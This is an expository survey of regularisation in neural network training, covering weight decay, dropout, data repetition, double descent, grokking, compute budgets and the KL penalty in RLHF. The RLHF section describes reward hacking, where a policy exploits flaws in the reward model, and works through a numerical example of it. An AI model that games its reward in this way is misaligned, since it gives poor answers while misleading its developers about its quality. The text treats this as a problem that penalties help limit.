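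$$\|W\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta N}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \frac{\text{length of step}}{\|W\|} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, a typical weight is about 0.07 and each step changes the weights by about 1.4% of their length. The constrained problem that AdamW appears to solve would allow weights of up to 10, so the limit rarely matters at these settings. Quadrupling either the decay or the learning rate doubles the relative step, and quadrupling the decay also halves the length of the weights.

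Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, report the same proportions and argue that decay in deep learning is mainly a second learning-rate setting. Their evidence comes from the practice of tuning the learning rate on a narrow model, to save money, and then using it for a wide one. Under μP, a popular set of rules for this, developers divide the learning rate by $m$ when the model becomes $m$ times as wide. In the researchers' tests on language models with up to a billion weights, this worked well only when they also multiplied the decay by $m$. That keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant, so later in training the wide model takes the same relative steps as the narrow one, contrary to what μP prescribes. Without decay, the weights keep growing and the relative steps keep shrinking, whatever schedule the engineer intended.

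Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the idea more directly. They trained one model with a weight decay of 0.1 and recorded its effective learning rate throughout. They then trained a second model with no decay, changing only its learning rate so that its effective learning rate matched the first model's. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, which is less than the shift of about 0.011 they got by changing only the random starting weights of their reference model. A different learning-rate schedule could therefore reproduce the effect of weight decay on the loss.

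The match is only approximate, because normalisation does not cancel the size of every weight in a language model. In a related test, removing one set of normalisation layers and fixing the adjustable scales in the rest raised the average difference between matched runs from 0.0023 to 0.0184. The experiments also covered only pretraining loss, in models with up to about a billion weights.

Even if decay mostly sets the step size, leaving it out can hurt performance. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared two versions of Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each matrix of weights as a unit. The version that applied decay to all the weights did much better at every model size tested, from 124 million to 720 million weights.

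### Dropout averages over many networks

Dropout works on the signals inside the network. For each training example, it makes a new random selection of units, keeping each with probability $p$ and setting the outputs of the others to zero. It divides the remaining outputs by $p$ so that the average signal stays the same. After training, the network uses all its units. Srivastava and colleagues give typical values of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.8 for units inside the network and about 0.8 for inputs such as image patches.

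One explanation for why dropout works is that units in an ordinary network come to depend on one another in ways that suit only the training data. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units. Training with dropout typically takes two to three times as long as training without it.

Linear regression shows exactly what dropout does to the objective. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ in example $i$, and multiply it by a random number $r_{ij}$ that equals $1/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. The average of $r_{ij}$ is 1 and its variance is

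$$p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2} - 1 = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The expected squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. The average prediction is the ordinary one, $\sum_j x_{ij}w_j$. Because the random numbers are independent, the variances of the separate terms add up. Summing over the examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j r_{ij}x_{ij}w_j\Big)^2 = \sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}w_j\Big)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j w_j^2\,\|x_j\|^2$$

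where $\|x_j\|^2 = \sum_i x_{ij}^2$. Averaged over the noise, dropout is a ridge penalty that weighs each coefficient by the size of its feature. At $p=0.5$ the factor in front is 1, and at $p=0.9$ it is about 0.11.

With a single feature, the minimum of this objective is exactly $p$ times the ordinary best fit. Dropout with $p=0.5$ therefore halves the coefficient however many examples there are, because $\|x_j\|^2$ grows along with the data. The effect of a Gaussian prior's penalty would fade as the data grew. If the data contain ten identical copies of the feature, the model can spread the coefficient across them, and the total shrinks by only 9%. Dropout thus favours solutions that spread weight across many features.

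Srivastava and colleagues had no such formula for deep networks, but dropout training still has a definite objective, the loss averaged over all the smaller networks that dropout could select. Each training step follows an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient. Small batches also add noise, but they give unbiased estimates of the original loss's gradient. Dropout replaces that loss, and longer training brings the model closer to the optimum of the replacement.

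A penalty that does not weaken with more data should be a poor choice when data are plentiful. Srivastava and colleagues saw a hint of this when dropout helped less with classifying news articles than it had with images and speech, possibly because they had more than 200,000 training articles and little overfitting to prevent.

Developers of language models have gradually stopped using dropout in pretraining. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) write that BERT, GPT-2 and T5, released between 2018 and 2020, were trained with 10% of units switched off, while the 2023 report on Meta's LLaMA does not mention dropout. To test this change, they trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights in a single pass over the data, switching off 0%, 10% or 30% of units. The models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text and did better on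 tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training also made the models worse. They kept dropout for fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) because that took more than one pass.

### When text is scarce

The value of these methods changes when developers have to repeat their data, because models can then overfit early. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an ordinary model reached its lowest held-out loss at epoch 16 of 100.

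Kim and colleagues found that the usual decay of 0.1 was far too weak for this setting. With 200 million tokens of text, they tuned the decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together for each model size. The best decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, which is about 30 times the usual value. With the usual decay, the largest model did worse than the 600-million-weight one. With tuned decay, the loss fell steadily with size and closely followed

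$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The formula gives 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. It has three constants fitted to only four model sizes, so the limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is a rough extrapolation.

Averaging the predictions of several smaller, separately trained models got below that limit. The best models for averaging had less weight decay and more passes over the data than the best single model, so each had overfitted more. Their errors partly cancel in the average, so preventing errors in each model is less important.

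Lovelace and colleagues measured how the benefit of decay depends on the supply of data. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient in their formula by about 70%. In a single pass over fresh text, though, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget. With 250 million distinct tokens, their formula predicted that strong decay would overtake the usual setting at about $3\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. At roughly three times that budget, they trained the model size and number of epochs that the formula recommended for each setting. Strong decay reached a perplexity of 20.3 and the usual decay 23.1. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

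The learning rate was the same for both settings. By the balance described above, ten times the decay also makes the steps about three times as large relative to the weights, once the weights have settled. Some of the harm on fresh text may therefore come from steps that were too large, and a lower learning rate might have removed that part.

Other sources of randomness can reduce the need for heavy decay. In the batch-size experiments described earlier, Min found that tuning the decay mattered a great deal with large batches, but with the best batch size, a decay of 0.3 was best from the first epoch until the model stopped improving. Cutting the documents into new sequences at every epoch lowered the best held-out loss from 3.124 to 3.064 with large batches, but only from 2.977 to 2.971 with small ones. Min had five times as much text as Kim and colleagues and found that decay mattered more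 when data were scarcer, so the two results are compatible.

Random masking hides part of the input. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested it by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal L(\tilde x)$$

Here $x$ is a passage of text, $\tilde x$ is the same passage with random tokens blanked out, and the model predicts the next token in both. (This $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term and is unrelated to weight decay.) The missing tokens are meant to keep the model from simply reciting a memorised passage. With 100 million distinct tokens and strong, tuned decay already in place, masking lowered the held-out loss of a 1.4-billion-weight model from 3.347 to 3.317. The reduction was only about 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights. In experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times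 the distinct text. Each step takes more computation, because the model processes both versions.

The same work sheds light on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked text instead of predicting one token after another. Earlier studies had found that they do better than ordinary language models on repeated data. With a decay of 0.1, a diffusion model did reach a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for an ordinary model of the same size. With strong decay, the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage came from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that had too little regularisation. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small reversal does not make ordinary models better.)

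Models can still overfit repeated data when their input is randomised. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes models trained for 32 epochs on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. After reaching its lowest point, held-out loss rose by 2.83 in the smaller model and 2.73 in the larger one. Replacing random input tokens reduced these rises to 1.58 and 2.04. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that diffusion models also overfit eventually, sooner if they are large and later if they have more distinct text. It adds that performance on practical tasks often starts to worsen much later than held-out loss does.

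### Decay and later fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, so held-out loss is only a stand-in for what they want. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) asked which decay setting produces the model that learns best from this further training. They pretrained models with different amounts of decay, fine-tuned each on the same tasks and compared the results.

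More weight decay in pretraining usually improved performance after fine-tuning, sometimes even when it had raised the pretraining loss. A model with a billion weights, pretrained on 140 tokens per weight, had the lowest held-out loss with a decay of 0.1. After fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, the version pretrained with a decay of 0.3 performed best. Among models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, a decay of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning at every size tested. The decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss was 0.5 or 0.6 in the smaller models and 1.0 in the largest, which had 4 billion weights.

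That last figure appears to conflict with the finding by Lovelace and colleagues that a decay of 1.0 is worse than 0.1 on fresh text. The two teams used different models, data and training settings, and since the effect of decay depends on the learning rate, the same value of $\lambda$ may not have the same effect in both. Han and colleagues still found the advantage after fine-tuning when they varied the learning rate and other settings. They suggest that decay helps by making the model's internal representations easier to separate with simple rules and by reducing overfitting. Their models had at most 4 billion weights, and the best decay fell with longer training, so the benefit may be smaller for models trained on far more text.

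### Fit, step size or neither

Dropout and random masking limit how closely the model can fit its training data. They change the objective so that the model must also predict well when some of its units are dropped or parts of the passage are masked, and this requirement remains however small the optimiser's steps become.

Weight decay limits the fit in plain linear regression, but in the pretraining runs with matched effective learning rates, nearly all of its effect on the loss came through the size of the steps relative to the weights. Decay can keep these relative steps larger, because the weights would grow without it.

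Weight decay clearly reduces overfitting on heavily repeated text, but why it does so is less certain. It may restrict what the network can represent, or it may keep the relative steps large enough for their noise to prevent memorisation. Repeating the matched experiment over many epochs would help to separate the two explanations. If a model without decay but with the same effective learning rate overfitted just as little, step size would explain the effect.

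Cautious weight decay is designed to leave the minima of the original loss where they are. It affects only which of several equally well-fitting solutions training reaches.

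## Whether training ever reaches a minimum, and whether a minimum does harm

Even without early stopping, weight decay or dropout, neural network training often doesn't reach a minimum of the training loss, and a model that does reach one is often no worse for it. The common description of these methods as ways of keeping a model away from the true minimum assumes the opposite in both cases.

### A loss with no lowest point

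Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the log-probability loss described earlier. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and gives an input $x$ the probability $\sigma(wx)$ of being positive. There are two training examples, a positive one at $x=1$ and a negative one at $x=-1$. Both have the same loss:

$$J(w) = \ln(1+e^{-w})$$

The loss is 0.31 at $w=1$, 0.0067 at $w=5$ and 0.000045 at $w=10$. It keeps falling as $w$ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite weight minimises it. Under gradient flow from $w=0$,

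$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^w}, \qquad w + e^w = 1 + t$$

so the weight grows roughly as $\ln t$. It is 6.9 at $t=1{,}000$ and 13.8 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. All this extra training does nothing for accuracy, because any positive weight classifies both examples correctly.

Label noise would create a minimum. If 10% of the labels at each point were wrong, the best weight would be $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which gives the majority label a probability of 90%. An L2 penalty (weight decay) would also create one. With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalised loss is lowest at about $w=3.4$.

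Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens with many weights. They assumed that the model is linear and that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. They proved that, with small enough steps, the weights grow as

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\ln t$, if at all. The vector $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as the model becomes surer of it. An example with a score of 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20, so the examples nearest the boundary end up setting its direction.

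The objective contains no term for the margin, so this regularisation is implicit, and it depends on the algorithm. In one test, Adam settled on a different direction. The loss falls as $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only as $1/\ln t$, so the boundary can still be improving when the loss is already tiny.

They saw a similar pattern in a deep network trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10:

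| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the share of mistakes fell. In the one-weight model, a new example with an unexpected label has a loss of $\ln(1+e^w)$, or about 6.9 at $t=1{,}000$ and 13.8 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The few remaining mistakes therefore add more to the loss as the weights grow. An engineer who stopped this network when the validation loss was lowest would have kept a less accurate model, so Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error instead. If the probabilities matter, as in a medical risk score, the rising loss is a real problem because the model has become overconfident.

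### Weights that keep moving

Training can fail to settle even when a minimum exists. On the loss $(w-3)^2$, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight from 0 to 6, back to 0, and so on forever. The loss stays at 9 and the slope alternates between −6 and 6. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss with curvature $s$ converges only if the learning rate is below $2/s$, which is 1 here because the curvature is 2.

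Large networks can also stop improving without reaching a minimum. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs, and measured the gradient over the training set. With a constant learning rate, the loss levelled off but the gradient stayed roughly the same size. One run, extended to 300 epochs, made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and its gradient did not shrink. A language model behaved the same way, though on CIFAR-10, an easier image dataset, the gradient could fall to zero. Their explanation for the plateau is that the weights keep moving among a set of positions whose average loss is stable.

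*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how a neural network can keep making progress while its weights bounce from side to side. The study used gradient descent on the whole training set, so the bouncing did not come from random batches. During training, the curvature in the steepest direction tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weights then start to bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss briefly rises. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the bounces would grow without limit. In a neural network, they push the weights towards a flatter part of the valley, and the bounces shrink again. Averaged over time, the weights follow a smooth path along the valley, and the loss on that path falls steadily.

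*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that language models are not at a minimum. It covers over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of up to 787 million weights. Throughout the runs, the loss curved downwards in some directions, even after allowing for AdamW's scaling of each weight and its weight decay. This rules out a local minimum, where the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. The downward curvature was slight, usually less than a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. Bouncing at the stability limit was also common, but it stopped after large enough cuts in the learning rate and did not appear with small batches.

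The gradient can be large even when little improvement remains. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, and the gradient more than doubled towards the end. The rise came from weight decay interacting with normalisation layers and the falling learning rate. Halving the weights before a normalisation layer doubles the gradient without changing the predictions. Adjusting the decay to follow the learning rate largely removed the rise and lowered the loss. The size of the gradient is therefore a poor measure of how far a modern network is from its best loss, and the curvature measurements are better evidence that training does not stop at a minimum.

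### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks don't always behave like the ninth-degree polynomial, which was ruined by fitting noisy data perfectly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports that researchers had noticed by 2015 that making a network larger could keep lowering its error on new images even after it fitted every training image.

The best-known demonstration is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, so the images gave no information about the labels. A network with 1.6 million weights still learned to match the random labels on all 50,000 training images. On new images it scored 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. They then trained the same network on the real labels with no weight decay or other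 explicit regularisation. It again fitted 100% of the training images, and it classified 85.8% of new ones correctly.

Both fits were perfect, so a perfect fit alone does not make a model bad. Explicit regularisation modestly raised accuracy on real labels, to 86.0% with weight decay and to 89.3% with random cropping of the training images and no weight decay. Even with dropout and weight decay, a larger network fitted about 90% of the random labels on ImageNet, so regularisation did not prevent memorisation.

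Noisy labels still do harm, and the error on new images rose steadily as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised a larger share of the labels. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes later findings that networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, so early stopping can prevent them from fitting the mislabelled ones. Early stopping tends to help little when the labels are clean and the classes are clearly distinct.

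### Double descent

Engineers used to expect error on new data to fall and then rise as they made a model larger. In many cases it then falls again, which researchers call double descent. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) traces the idea back to at least 1992, when Krogh and Hertz derived it for linear regression.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Deep Double Descent* (2019), by some of the researchers who studied double descent in deep networks, illustrates it by fitting polynomials to ten points. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten weights, so only one curve fits the points exactly, and it strays from the true curve. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has 1,001 weights, so infinitely many curves fit exactly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which stays close to the true curve. Both polynomials reach a training loss of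 zero, so how well they match the true curve depends on which minimum training finds.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same shape in modern networks, both as the networks got larger and as they trained for longer. During longer training, error on new data can rise for many epochs before falling again, so a patience rule could end training during the rise. But in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which used CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, only sufficiently wide networks went through a second descent within 4,000 epochs. The second descent may not go lower than the first, so an engineer with enough compute to keep training has reason to compare the lowest error reached in each.

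The 2020 paper also proposed flooding, a way to keep training without driving the loss to zero. Flooding reverses the gradient step whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level, so the loss hovers around that level. With this method, the loss on new data went through a double descent in only about 100 epochs. Continued training can help even when the training loss is kept from falling further.

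### Grokking

In grokking, a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in small networks on tasks such as filling in the gaps in an arithmetic table. A network could learn all its training entries while doing no better than chance on the others, then get the others right after much more training. Smaller training sets required more training.

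Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked the delay in grokking to the size of the weights. In their account, many weight sizes allow a good fit to the training data, but only an intermediate range gives good results on new data. A network that starts with large weights fits the training data quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights into that range. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. If they are right, then during the delay the network has finished fitting the training data but has not finished minimising the penalised objective.

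Lowering the cross-entropy loss further can even delay the improvement on new data. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that once a network has overfitted, its gradient mostly scales up the existing weights. This lowers the loss without changing which answer the network ranks first, as in the one-weight example. Removing this part of each optimiser step led to good performance on new data.

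Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. There is less evidence that it matters for language models. In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026), shrinking the weights of two language models, with 14 million and 38 million weights, after they closely fit their training data reduced held-out loss slightly further, but smaller weights did not reliably mean better performance.

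### Stopping when the budget runs out

Most large language models stop training only because the computing budget has run out. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

for $N$ weights and $D$ tokens. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to learn from fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training chooses the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

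*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended training very large models and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Given ten times the compute, it recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the model and the data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Their own model used 20 tokens per weight, which became the usual rule of thumb.

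Developers now often train small models for far longer than that. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of why. It was fitted to other models and data, so the comparison between rows matters more than the exact values:

| Weights | Tokens | Training operations | Predicted loss |
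|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 160 billion | $8\times10^{21}$ | 2.16 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | $7\times10^{23}$ | 1.95 |
| 77 billion | 1.5 trillion | $7\times10^{23}$ | 1.93 |

For the same training budget, the larger model has a slightly lower loss, but each use costs about ten times as much. A developer who expects many users may well prefer the smaller model.

All three runs stop while the loss is still falling. In the formula, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about 12 times as many tokens, and no finite number of tokens removes it entirely. The developers would prefer a lower loss, but they stop because further improvement costs too much.

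### What "incomplete" means in a single pass

In a single pass over the data, the program computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights. The training loss therefore also measures performance on new text, except where the data contains duplicates.

Training is still incomplete in two ways. One pass is too few to minimise the loss on the training text, and the model has not reached the lowest loss on new text that a model of its size could achieve. For the 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a lowest loss of 1.86, compared with 1.95 when training stops. Training on more fresh text would narrow that gap, so stopping there does not protect the model.

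When training repeats text, overfitting gives a reason to stop besides saving compute. Lovelace and colleagues compared two recommendations for a budget of $2\times10^{19}$ operations and 500 million distinct tokens. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which counts repeated text as new, gave 700 million weights and ten passes. The formula of Lovelace and colleagues, which includes an overfitting term, gave 2.2 billion weights and only three passes, since more repetition would have added to the overfitting. When they trained both models, the first reached a perplexity of 20.4 and the second 17.7.

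### Reasons for stopping short

Engineers may use the same practice for more than one reason. Distrust of the objective matters most when the objective is a learned reward.

| Reason | Likely effect of more optimisation | Practices that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in limited data | The model fits accidents of the training examples, though a later recovery is possible | Early stopping on held-out data, stronger weight decay, dropout, random masking |
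| Cost | The model keeps improving, but too slowly to justify the expense | A fixed computing budget, compute-optimal choice of model size and data |
| No attainable minimum | The weights keep growing, with little or no gain in accuracy | A limit on training time, an L2 penalty |
| Distrust of the objective | The score rises while the answers may get worse | A KL penalty or KL budget, early stopping judged by a more trusted measure |

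## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers add a KL penalty mainly because a very high score may mean that the policy has found a flaw in the reward model. Lambert reports in *Regularization*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, that most RLHF implementations use such a penalty as of 2026. Developers who train models to reason and to operate computers have increasingly dropped it.

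### The objective and its optimum

Developers normally start with a language model that they have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and they keep an unchanging copy of it as the reference policy. In each round of training, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. For one prompt, the penalised objective is

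$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The sum is the expected proxy reward, the average score of the policy's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. With $\beta=2$, moving one nat further from the reference policy increases the objective only if it raises the average score by more than two points.

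No program can add up every possible response, so the software estimates the divergence from samples. For each response the policy writes, it compares the probabilities under the two models and changes the score to

$$r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose the policy gives a response a 10% chance and the reference policy gives it 1%. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so with $\beta=2$ the response loses 4.6 points. A response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference policy gains points. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) says the penalty is meant to preserve the knowledge already in the reference policy and to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores with poor answers.

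The optimum has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities under the fraction line do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

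A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. To get this policy, we multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response that the reference policy never gives still has probability zero, whatever its score.

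### Three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time, and 1% of the time an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5. With $\beta=2$, the three reference probabilities become

$$0.90\times e^0 = 0.900, \qquad 0.09\times e^{0.5} = 0.148, \qquad 0.01\times e^{2.5} = 0.122$$

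These add up to 1.170, so the exploit ends up with $0.122/1.170$, or about 10%. Other values of $\beta$ give the following optima:

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 77% | 13% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 34% | 9% | 56% | 2.92 | 1.95 |
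| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99% | 4.97 | 4.53 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 | 4.61 |

Halving $\beta$ from 2 to 1 raises the exploit's share from about 10% to about 56%. The good answer's share rises at first, because it also scores higher than the ordinary answer, but then falls as the exploit takes a larger share. The expected proxy reward increases from each row of the table to the next, even when the good answer's share is falling, which is why researchers measure over-optimisation with a separate gold reward.

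Training settles at these values because every answer then has the same adjusted score. No answer scores above the average, so none is reinforced further. At the optimum for $\beta=1$, the exploit is about 56 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The logarithm of 56 is about 4.03, so the exploit's score falls from 5 to 0.97. The good answer is slightly more likely than before and also ends up at 0.97. The ordinary answer is less likely, so its score rises from 0 to 0.97.

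The penalty protects better against exploits that the reference policy rarely produces. If the reference policy gave the exploit one time in a million instead of one in a hundred, the optimum with $\beta=1$ would give it about one time in 7,800. But a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted source's actions, limits how much likelier a response can become, and the penalty does not. At $\beta=1$, a reward lead of 14 points would make even the one-in-a-million exploit more common than the ordinary answer.

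The standard penalty also strongly discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but discourages lost variety fairly weakly. If the policy stopped giving ordinary answers, which the reference policy gives 90% of the time, and kept the other two in their original proportions, the divergence would be 2.3 nats. If the two policies were swapped in the formula, the divergence would be infinite.

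### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Like the penalty on squared weights, the KL penalty can be read in terms of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as evidence about which responses are good, and $\beta$ setting how far to trust that evidence. In the three-answer example, the prior odds of the exploit against the ordinary answer are 1 to 90. With $\beta=2$, the exploit's 5-point lead in reward multiplies these odds by $e^{2.5}\approx 12$, giving 12 to 90. With $\beta=1$, the same lead multiplies them by $e^5\approx 148$, giving 148 to 90.

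The penalised objective $J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the Bayesian posterior $\pi^*$, so every increase in $J(\pi)$ brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$. Training is therefore a form of approximate inference, which statisticians call variational inference.

Developers could in principle sample from $\pi^*$ without any training, by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each one with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In the example with $\beta=2$, they would keep every exploit, 14% of the good answers and 8% of the ordinary ones, which yields exactly the mixture in the table. They would need about ten draws for each answer they kept, or about 56 with $\beta=1$. Training takes more compute at the start but less for each later answer. Separating the target from the method used to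 reach it also helps with diagnosis, since a bad result can come from a bad target or from training that didn't reach the target.

Without the KL penalty, the prior no longer affects the optimum, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on some mixture of the top responses if several tie. This collapse differs from reward hacking because it would happen even with a flawless reward. If one story about a dragon were slightly better than a thousand others, the optimal policy without a penalty would produce that story every time.

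Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a model to give the same answer every time. Always giving the same correct answer is fine when a user asks for the boiling point of water, but a user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Critics of the Bayesian reading argue that developers should put that variety into the reward. They see closeness to the original text distribution as a shortcut that is useful until someone writes a better objective. Defenders doubt that people will ever be able to reliably score qualities as hard to judge as truthfulness. If they are right, the objective will never become trustworthy, and closeness to human writing will remain valuable.

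The Bayesian reading explains what the penalised objective targets, but it does not show that the target is good. In the example with $\beta=1$, the update that gives the exploit 56% is correct, but the evidence for it is faulty.

### Setting the price of divergence

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so a value that works with one reward model may make the penalty far too weak with another. Developers can instead fix a KL budget, the amount of divergence that training may use, and have the software adjust $\beta$ to stay within it.

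Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, describes how the first work to apply RLHF to language models did this in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each update:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\Big(1+0.1\,\operatorname{clip}\big(D/D^*-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\big)\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the current divergence and $D^*$ is the target. The clip function limits the relative error, $D/D^*-1$, to at most 0.2 in either direction. If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the function reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, $\beta$ doubles after 35 updates, and the larger penalty brings the divergence back down. Once the divergence falls below the target, $\beta$ shrinks and lets the policy diverge further. Runs with different random seeds end up at about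 the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

Most developers have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$, or to none. According to Lambert, the popular training library TRL once included this controller but no longer does, and another library, open-instruct, now uses a fixed value of 0.05. Developers still watch the divergence during training, because a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

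According to Lambert's chapter, the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, added ordinary text prediction to the objective alongside the KL penalty because RLHF had made the model worse at standard language tasks. This term rewards the policy for continuing to predict text well, regardless of how far it diverges from the reference policy.

### PPO's limit on each update

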